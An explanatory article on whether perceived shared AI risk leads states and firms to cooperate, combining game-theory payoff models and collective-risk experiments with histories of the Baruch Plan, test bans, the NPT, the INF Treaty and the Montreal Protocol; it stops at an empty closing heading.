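# International coordination on advanced AI under perceived shared risk

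## Why a shared danger may or may not lead to cooperation

International coordination on advanced AI happens when two or more states or companies change what they do with AI because each expects the others to do the same, whether under a signed treaty or a tacit understanding. Most of the effort concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the United States and Alibaba in China, so agreement between those two countries matters most. Most other states have no frontier developer, but a disaster caused by another country would still affect them.

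Many of the people who run this competition describe the technology as a danger to everyone, including themselves. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed the idea. Also in September, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

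Such statements express a perceived shared risk, a danger that each party believes would also harm itself, whatever the danger's true size. Parties who share this belief may still not cooperate, for reasons that basic game theory explains.

### What the parties fear

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) contains the closest thing to an agreed list of dangers. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, the list is divided into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as harm to labour markets and human autonomy.

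Malicious use, or misuse, is harm that people do with AI on purpose, for example in cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. Malfunctions include accidents and loss of control. Accidents begin with ordinary unreliability. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the experts cite examples such as invented information, flawed code and misleading medical advice, and they warn that AI agents, which work with more autonomy, make it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

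The parties do not share these dangers equally. Criminals with a capable model can attack either country, but a government may regard its own ability to mount AI-driven cyberattacks as an asset. Loss of control is the purest case of a common danger. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat it as a public cost, since a system that escapes control threatens its developer and the rival alike. Their subject is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. (The White House now also uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, because Trump dislikes the word AI, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains.)

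### Why race anyway?

The potential rewards of building advanced AI first may discourage cooperation. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider AI that could substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic and military relevance. Whoever builds it first might gain new markets, diplomatic leverage, military advantage and influence over technical standards. They cite estimates of AI's worldwide economic value as high as $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year.

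Fear of a rival also discourages cooperation. Political scientists describe a security dilemma, in which a country that tries to make itself safer alarms its neighbours, who cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and so build up their own forces. Similarly, a government that wants to develop AI slowly may still speed up because it expects its rival to. Critics of a halt make a similar argument. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which answered a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence by pointing out that Alibaba's chief executive had just announced a plan to build it, with more than $53 billion in investment.

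A country that leads in AI has another reason not to cooperate. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump told reporters the day after his September summit with Xi Jinping, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

### Two states, two choices

Suppose two states must each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to Hold (develop AI slowly enough to be safe) or to Race. Assume at first that nothing can go wrong. If both hold, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 5 and the holder gets 0. If both race, each gets 2.

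The model can include the danger by assuming that if at least one state races, catastrophe occurs with probability *p* and both states get −10 instead of their original payoffs. A lone racer's expected payoff is then 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 5 − 15*p*. The other entries are calculated in the same way.

| Expected payoff to a state | The other holds | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds | 3 | −10*p* |
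| It races | 5 − 15*p* | 2 − 12*p* |

The right-hand column is discouraging because, when the rival races, racing beats holding for every *p* below 1. The rival has already created the danger, so a state that holds back faces the same risk of catastrophe and gives up its share of the gains.

In the left-hand column, racing is better than holding only if 5 − 15*p* is more than 3, so *p* must be below 2/15, or about 13 percent. Below that figure, racing is the better choice whatever the other state does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. Yet both states would do better if both held. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when both states are quite afraid. Two governments could agree that racing carries a one-in-ten chance of ruin and still race, each with an expected payoff of 0.8 instead of the 3 they would get if both held.

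Once *p* exceeds 2/15, holding becomes the best reply to a state that holds, while racing remains the best reply to a state that races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both "everyone holds" and "everyone races" are stable, and a state's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold. Holding is worthwhile once that probability exceeds (2 − 2*p*)/(13*p*). The more a state fears the catastrophe, the less confident it needs to be that its rival will hold. The required confidence is about 62 percent when *p* is 0.2 and 36 percent when *p* is 0.3.

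Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence between the United States and China is a "trust dilemma", their name for the assurance structure. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They reply that, under the same assumptions, a race makes great-power war and loss of control more likely, so a state that puts survival first should want to avoid it. Abraham and colleagues put the prisoner's dilemma in their title, but they find that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived costs exceed the advantage of being first, though countries may still race. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how large the risk is and how much a country would gain by winning.

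Roussel and colleagues try to locate the boundary between racing and cooperation. In their model, which builds on the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, racing makes a state faster but carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if that state wins. When two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence, the model produces a race resembling a prisoner's dilemma as long as the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in a trust game, and above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Greater uncertainty about the technology lowers the two boundaries to roughly 0.8 and 2.2, since neither state can then be sure that racing would win. When one state is well ahead, the model allows a further outcome, which they call Subversion,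 in which the leader is far enough ahead to pause and the laggard races to catch up.

### When the two disagree

So far both states have had the same *p*, a major simplification that Abraham and colleagues also make. Suppose instead that the first state puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.3 and the second puts it at 0.05. The second state will race whatever the first does. If the first holds, the second expects 4.25 from racing and 3 from holding; if the first races, it expects 1.4 from racing and −0.5 from holding. The first state can foresee this and knows that its own restraint would not make it safe. It expects −3 from holding and −1.6 from racing, so it races too, even though it considers the outcome a disaster.

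The two presidents' public statements look like this case. Trump compared fears about AI to "hoaxes", a label he also applies to climate change, and told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes". Xi told Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). At their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi again asked for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But public statements are weak evidence of belief, because a country that is behind gains from a general slowdown and has a motive to sound worried, while the country that is ahead has a motive to sound calm.

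This creates a second problem, because a state must judge what its rival believes. Suppose both states privately put *p* at 0.3, but each thinks the other puts it at 0.05. Each expects the other to race, so both race, even though both are worried enough to have held back. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the incentives will keep favouring acceleration until countries build coordination on "common knowledge" of the global risks, a technical term meaning that each side knows the risks, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

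Even with common knowledge, a state can't be sure what the other side is doing in its data centres. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. (Methods for checking on AI are covered later, with the treaty designs.) In the assurance game, nobody gains by cheating on a partner who holds, so inspection only has to reassure each side that the other is holding. A sceptic does gain by cheating, so inspection has to deter it. The state that puts *p* at 0.05 gains 1.25 by racing against a holder. If inspectors had an even chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed 2.5 to remove the temptation. The sceptic might still sign such a deal, since by its own estimate mutual holding is worth 3 and mutual racing only 1.4.

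To cooperate, each side needs to believe in the danger, know that the other side believes in it too, and have a means of verification. A scientific report may persuade both sides of the danger without meeting the other two needs.

### When a second racer adds to the danger

The example has assumed that two racers are no more dangerous than one. The outlook is more hopeful if a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose a lone racer causes catastrophe with probability 0.2 and two racers cause it with probability 0.4. If the other state races, holding is now worth −2 and racing −2.8. If the other state holds, holding is worth 3 and racing 2. Each state does better by holding whatever the other does, so it holds even if it distrusts the other completely.

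If the lone risk is 0.2, the joint risk must exceed one third for this to happen. Two independent projects, each with a 0.2 chance of disaster, would give a joint risk of 0.36, which is just enough, and competition could raise it further by tempting both to skimp on safety. If both projects had the same hidden flaw, however, the second would add little risk. Such results are sensitive to how the risk varies with the players' actions. In *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016) analysed a general class of games in which contributions reduce a common risk, and found that the shape of the risk curve strongly affects whether cooperation is feasible.

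Fudenberg and Koh arrive at a similar pattern in a model that runs over time. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, from a standstill to a maximum speed of 1, while a safety threshold (the state of safety research, say) advances at a fixed speed *g*, somewhere between the two. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit and β the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh then condense the danger into one number, the "effective hazard", and compare it with two cutoffs:

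- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from level positions is not.
- From there up to (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

In one simulation in the middle range, a firm with a small lead slows down alone while its rival keeps racing. It earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The difference is slight, but a profit-maximising firm would race. Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make slowing down more profitable relative to racing.

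When the firms interact over time, each can also threaten to race forever if the other stops pacing, which it cannot do in the one-shot example. The threat works only if a breach is detected. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm hide its newest models for a fixed period before deployment, during which a firm that cheats can build a lead. In the middle range of hazard, pacing may then be sustainable only if this period is short enough. When the hazard is low, pacing cannot be sustained however open the firms are.

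*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) roughly estimates how tempting a breach would be. It assumes that outright victory is worth at most 1.5 times a state's position under an agreement, and that the chance of catastrophe without one is 10 percent. If losing is worth nothing, a state would need about a 74 percent chance of winning for breaching the agreement to be worthwhile. A confident leading state might believe its chances were that good.

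### Laboratory tests

Economists and biologists have run experiments on cooperation under a shared danger, usually with climate change in mind. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, players put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version of the game. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a 2018 study that reran the 90 percent version, reports that most of the 2008 groups missed the target and that only about half reached it even at 90 percent.

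The failures at a 10 percent risk of loss are unsurprising. A player who pays a fair share of €20 in a group that succeeds keeps €20, while one who pays nothing in a group that fails expects to keep €36. At 50 percent, both expect €20. At 90 percent, the player in the failing group expects only €4, a fifth of what cooperation would have left. About half the groups still failed at 90 percent, even though all the players knew this.

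Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how people behave when nobody knows exactly where a danger begins. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, for 40 games of ten players each. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid each member €0.05. In the basic version, each member lost €15 if the group fell short of a threshold of 150 chips. Other versions made the loss uncertain (between €10 and €20), the threshold uncertain (between 100 and 200 chips), or both, and a computerised spinning wheel set the uncertain values after the players had contributed. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and announced individual pledges, neither of them binding.

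| Version | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Mean target proposed | Mean group pledge | Mean chips contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both known | 8 of 10 | 152 | 147 | 151 |
| Loss uncertain | 10 of 10 | 149 | 144 | 156 |
| Threshold uncertain | 0 of 10 | 166 | 158 | 77 |
| Both uncertain | 0 of 10 | 167 | 155 | 80 |

Catastrophe was rare when players knew the threshold, and in both cases where it occurred, one player had given far less than they pledged. Players who were uncertain of the threshold pledged more but gave about half as much as those who knew it.

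Cooperation collapsed under an uncertain threshold because players no longer gained individually by contributing. When the threshold is known to be 150 chips and a group is on course to meet it exactly, a player who withholds one expensive chip saves €1 but causes a €15 loss. When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each extra chip in that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The chip costs the player €1 but returns €0.05 and reduces the player's expected loss by €0.15, while the benefit to the group of ten totals €2. Uncertainty about the threshold, but not about the size of the loss, turned an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

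Later work qualifies this result. Barrett and Dannenberg found in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* that groups cope with a little uncertainty about the threshold but fail when there is a lot. According to the literature reviewed in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups also cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is no threshold. In the experiment reported in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, messages about mood and prospects improved results even in culturally mixed groups, though they had no effect on committed free riders.

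### From students to states

Barrett and Dannenberg did not tell their players that the game was about climate, and they think the results apply equally to other dangerous thresholds. AI looks more like the version of their game with an uncertain threshold, because nobody can say how capable AI would have to be for people to lose control of it. If the parallel holds, research that narrows down where the danger begins would do more for cooperation than further warnings about how bad it could be.

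In some respects, the laboratory made cooperation easy. The experimenters set and announced the odds of loss, so no player could deny that the danger was real. They also counted the chips, which gave perfect verification at no cost. A player who held back saved a few euros but gained no power over the others, whereas a state that races hopes to gain a permanent lead over its rival. The players were also individuals rather than states. Roussel and colleagues list this among the limits of their own model, noting that a party facing an election every four years may act against its country's long-term interest. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, came a little closer to real negotiations by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three, though a group of three is still very different from a government.

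States have tools that the students lacked, most importantly the power to change the payoffs. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricted the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. It barred certain trade with countries that did not join, so once enough countries had joined, those outside lost more by staying out than they could gain by free riding.

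## Earlier agreements made under shared fear, 1945 to 1991

Proposals for AI treaties draw heavily on the agreements that governments made about nuclear weapons, biological weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals between 1945 and 1991. Some of those agreements lasted for decades. But the Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention from the start, and the Baruch Plan, the first and most ambitious proposal, never got beyond a committee vote. Governments were afraid in every case, so fear can't explain why some agreements held and others didn't.

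### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, but the Soviet Union was expected to build its own. A committee under Dean Acheson, the US under-secretary of state, and the public administrator David Lilienthal looked for a way to avoid an arms race. They doubted that a ban policed by inspectors would work, because a country with a civilian nuclear industry could lawfully do almost everything needed to build a bomb. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Baruch Plan*, they proposed an international authority that would have sole ownership of the technology and promote its peaceful uses.

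The financier Bernard Baruch took over most of this design and presented it to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946, Atomic Archive), describes an Authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium and thorium, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, so that its staff could recognise a secret bomb project. Its monopoly would also simplify inspection, because any dangerous plant run by someone else would be a violation, whatever its owner intended.

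Baruch also demanded that no veto protect a state that broke its promise, although the UN Charter lets each of five great powers veto penalties. He thought a country would need several years to build a bomb from scratch but only 12 months if it seized one of the Authority's plants, which left little time for debate. He did not expect fear to replace enforcement, and told the commission that "terror is not enough to inhibit the use of the atomic bomb."

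The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should act first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system of control was working. By then the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to uranium surveys and left bomb research to an Authority in which the Americans and their friends could expect a majority. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later. He wanted the reverse order, beginning with a convention that would ban the bomb and have its owners destroy their stocks within three months. He also wanted to keep the veto.

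The commission adopted the American approach on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, *New York Herald Tribune*). But the plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. OSTI's *International Control*, part of a US Energy Department history, says the plan was dead by early 1947. It explains that the United States was demobilising its conventional forces in Europe and would not give up its deterrent without adequate controls, while the Soviet Union would not give up its veto. Neither side had paused its programme. The Americans tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll less than six weeks after Baruch's speech, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949.

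Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. This suggests that a fairer order of steps might have saved the plan. However, Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. If Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did, he was not in an assurance game, and no reordering of the steps would have changed his mind.

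### The hotline and the test ban

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for 13 days the two governments tried to avoid a war. Their messages took hours to encode, send and translate. Nikita Khrushchev announced the missiles' withdrawal over Moscow radio, partly to save time.

Eight months later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a teleprinter link that entered service on 30 August 1963. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why American aircraft were heading towards the ship. The hotline is the standard example of a confidence-building measure, a modest step that makes misunderstanding less likely without limiting what either side may build. The AI incident channel that China and the United States agreed to open in September 2026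 follows the same idea.

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Fallout from testing was already doing harm. An American test in 1954 had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and by the early 1960s researchers were finding radioactive strontium in children's teeth.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to check them. Seismologists could not yet reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted about seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The three governments could ban tests above ground without inspectors because aircraft could collect the debris far from the site.

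All three largely kept the treaty, although some underground tests leaked radioactive material across borders. France and China never signed it and continued testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, because the three countries moved their tests underground and continued them for almost three decades.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

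In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Neither superpower wanted that. The Soviet Union was especially worried about a nuclear-armed West Germany, and the United States did not want its allies starting nuclear wars on their own. In 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

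The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an unequal bargain. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons, but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. They also accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957.

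These inspections work much like a financial audit. A government declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with the government's declaration. They aim to notice quickly if anyone removes enough for one bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

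Nuclear inspections were weak because they relied on each state's own declaration. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iraq, a member in good standing, had been running a large nuclear weapons programme, much of it at undeclared sites. The agency responded in 1997 with a model protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but states may choose whether to accept it.

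Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Nine is far fewer than Kennedy feared, but the treaty is only part of the reason. American protection removed one reason for allies such as South Korea to build a bomb, and American pressure stopped some that tried. Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" hope to copy the inspections. Nuclear inspectors, however, know what to count because nuclear energy, as *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) observes, consists of a well-defined set of techniques and needs specific materials that are unevenly spread around the world.

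### Two agreements from 1972

By the late 1960s American and Soviet warships were regularly harassing each other. Captains cut across the other side's bows and aimed guns at its ships, and pilots flew low over its decks. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Neither government wanted a reckless act by a junior officer to start a nuclear war.

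The chiefs of the US and Soviet navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement and signed it in Moscow in May 1972. It required ships to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions and refrain from simulated attacks. Officers from both navies would meet once a year to go through complaints. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet or where it could sail.

Dangerous encounters became less common but never stopped. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right to pass through coastal waters. The officers kept meeting through some of the worst years of the Cold War. Neither navy had much to gain by cheating, because both needed the same protection and a breach was always obvious to the crew on the receiving end.

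Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention a month before the naval agreement. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for weapons that are slow and hard to control, and because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The convention provided no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action.

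The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian drug business and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no right to inspect the sites. They learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

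Soviet leaders cheated on the convention even though the danger it covered could also have spread to their own people. One possible reason is that many in the programme, according to former participants, believed the Americans were cheating too. If so, the convention failed in both ways predicted by the simple game in the previous section. Without inspections, it could neither deter a government that wanted the weapons nor reassure one that was merely suspicious. Inspection is also unusually hard in biology because the same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, and a small laboratory may be enough.

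### WarGames and computer security

*WarGames* is one of two American films from 1983 that people often cite as proof that stories can change policy. In it, a teenager breaks into the US air defence command's computer, thinking he has found a new game, and nearly starts the Third World War. President Reagan saw it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened, according to the Reagan Library's film list.

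According to Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, a history of cyberwar, Reagan described the plot the following Wednesday to officials and members of Congress at a White House meeting about missiles and arms talks. Some of them struggled to hide their amusement. He asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether it could really happen. Vessey's staff passed the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who dealt with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. A week later Vessey told Reagan that the problem was "much worse than you think". Memos, studies and working groups followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed the directive NSDD-145, the first presidential policy on computer security.

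The film was only one of the causes of NSDD-145. The government had worried about computer and communications security for years, and the engineer Willis Ware had warned of the dangers of networked computers in 1967. *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (Aftergood, 2012) describes a Ford administration order about Soviet interception of private American communications. NSDD-145 replaced a directive that President Carter had issued in 1977.

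The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) is an early draft of the new policy. In a note dated 7 September 1983, an official explained that a member of the National Security Council staff had assembled a small group to rewrite Carter's directive. The group first met on 29 August, less than three months after Reagan's question, and worked from a draft by the NSA. The official didn't mention the film, but did write that adding computers to a telecommunications policy greatly changed its scope, and that the NSA's new role was controversial. The addition of computers fits Kaplan's account, since Reagan had asked about them, but the timing alone can't rule out that the group would have added them anyway.

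The film probably led a president who had not been thinking about the problem to listen to officials who already had a solution. Kaplan reports that the screenwriters had consulted one of the experts, Ware, who had helped design software for the air defence command. He told them their plot was plausible, because officers who wanted to work from home sometimes left a connection open.

The policy did not last in its original form. The White House directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), gave the NSA's director broad authority over standards for government systems and a role in helping private companies. Congress objected to giving a spy agency such power at home and passed a law to take it away. The film had more influence on a different law. According to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan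 Administration* (2018), lawmakers watched clips of it at hearings on the bill that grew into the main American statute against hacking.

All these measures were domestic and meant to protect American computers. The United States could do this without Soviet cooperation, so *WarGames* is weak evidence that a film can bring rivals to an agreement.

### The Day After

About 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, when ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983 (Overpeck, 2012, *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'*). Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties. Conservatives feared that the film would frighten the public into supporting disarmament, and psychologists prepared for an emotional emergency.

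The broadcast did not have the effects that campaigners had hoped for or conservatives had feared. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, before and after it aired. Opinions about armaments and nuclear war stayed much the same, and the one surprising change was a rise in support for Reagan. Overpeck mentions a George Washington University poll that found no change in support for the freeze, which up to eight in ten Americans had already backed in 1982. The telephone hotlines for distressed viewers were mostly quiet. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986), based on a survey of parents the next night, found that the film had not upset children much overall, though it upset older children more.

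Opinion on policy may be too narrow a measure. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned the same households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. People now thought about nuclear war more, rated their chances of survival lower and felt less able to prevent a war. Yet they were also more likely to say that they intended to do something about it, especially if they had watched. Many of the changes appeared in people who had not seen the film as well, which suggests that weeks of publicity had an effect of their own. (It also makes the film's separate contribution hard to measure, since other news could have affected everyone too.)

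Reagan saw the television film *The Day After* before it was broadcast. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October, he wrote that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in a work also called *The Day After*, connects the film with "Reagan's reversal", the president's turn from confrontation to diplomacy, and credits the broadcast and its aftermath with making the world safer. But Reagan went on to write in the diary that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that nuclear war never happened, both of which he already believed.

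Five weeks later, in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 18 November, Reagan called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that George Shultz, the secretary of state, would go on ABC after the broadcast to present it as an argument for existing policy. Overpeck finds no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy, and the new American missiles went to Europe on schedule. In recollections published by The Washington Times (2018), someone who had watched hundreds of films with Reagan believed that only *WarGames* had influenced his thinking as president.

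### The alien threat and the INF Treaty

When Reagan first met the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva in November 1985, he asked him privately whether their two countries would help each other if aliens attacked the Earth. According to New America, the question flummoxed Gorbachev, but Gorbachev later recalled answering that they certainly would. Reagan liked the idea enough to repeat it in public, including at the United Nations in 1987, which frustrated his adviser Colin Powell.

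As a theory of cooperation, the remark leaves out what made the nuclear problem hard. Unlike aliens, the nuclear weapons that threatened both countries also belonged to them, and each side believed that its own weapons kept it safe.

The treaty that followed two years later owed more to other causes. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying a new missile, the SS-20, that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO answered with a plan to station American missiles there while offering to negotiate. In November 1981, two years before *The Day After*, Reagan proposed that neither side have any such missiles. On 23 November 1983, three days after the broadcast, Soviet negotiators walked out because the first American missiles were arriving.

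That same month, NATO rehearsed the procedures for launching nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, which the Soviet Union may have mistaken for preparations for a real attack. A British spy inside the KGB had already reported that Soviet leaders were growing paranoid, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Lessons from Reagan 1983 war scare* (2013). How close the world came to war remains uncertain. Gorbachev, then in the Politburo, recalled celebrating the anniversary of the revolution as planned and knowing nothing of an alert, according to the Heritage Foundation's *"1983" and "The Brink" Review*.

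Officials briefed Reagan on these fears on 18 November. He wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Americans should tell them nobody intended to do it. He and Shultz discussed a small group of experts who could help open channels to Moscow. The film had left him determined in October to keep a deterrent, but learning that the Soviets were afraid made him want to talk. He gave a noticeably more conciliatory speech in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power.

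One diary isn't enough to separate these influences completely. The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983* describes another from about the same time. In his first full briefing on the nuclear war plans, Reagan learned that even a "winnable" war would kill at least 60 million people. Kaplan dates the change of course later, to Reagan's second term and especially to Gorbachev's arrival.

The deadlock ended because Soviet policy changed. Gorbachev had inherited a weak economy with an enormous military budget, and he wanted to spend less on the arms race. The American missiles in West Germany could also reach Soviet territory within minutes, which gave him a strong reason to give up the SS-20s in exchange for their removal. At first he insisted that any deal also limit Reagan's planned missile defence system, but he dropped that condition in February 1987.

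Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspections on Soviet soil, which his predecessors had resisted since the Baruch Plan of 1946. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side told the other how many it had and where they were. Inspectors checked the figures, watched the missiles' destruction and visited former bases at short notice. Each country could also station a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories. By June 1991 the two had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet. The inspections ended in 2001, but the treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile.

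### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful of these agreements dealt with the ozone layer, not weapons. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The extra ultraviolet light would cause more skin cancer everywhere. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone above Antarctica.

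Governments agreed in Montreal in September 1987 to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. They confirmed soon afterwards that CFCs were responsible, and in 1990 the treaty's members decided to phase the gases out by 2000. The members had designed the treaty so that they could tighten it as the evidence improved.

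The chemical industry made agreement on CFCs much easier. DuPont, the largest producer, had fought regulation for years. By 1986 it said it could develop substitutes if rules created a market for them, and a firm with a substitute to sell can gain from a ban on the old product. In 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. The treaty gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them switch. Its trade restrictions on non-members discouraged companies from moving factories to countries outside the treaty.

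Every UN member state has now joined the Montreal Protocol. Compliance has been good but not perfect, and scientists can detect violations by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that the level of one banned gas was falling more slowly than expected, and they later traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040.

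### What the successes had in common

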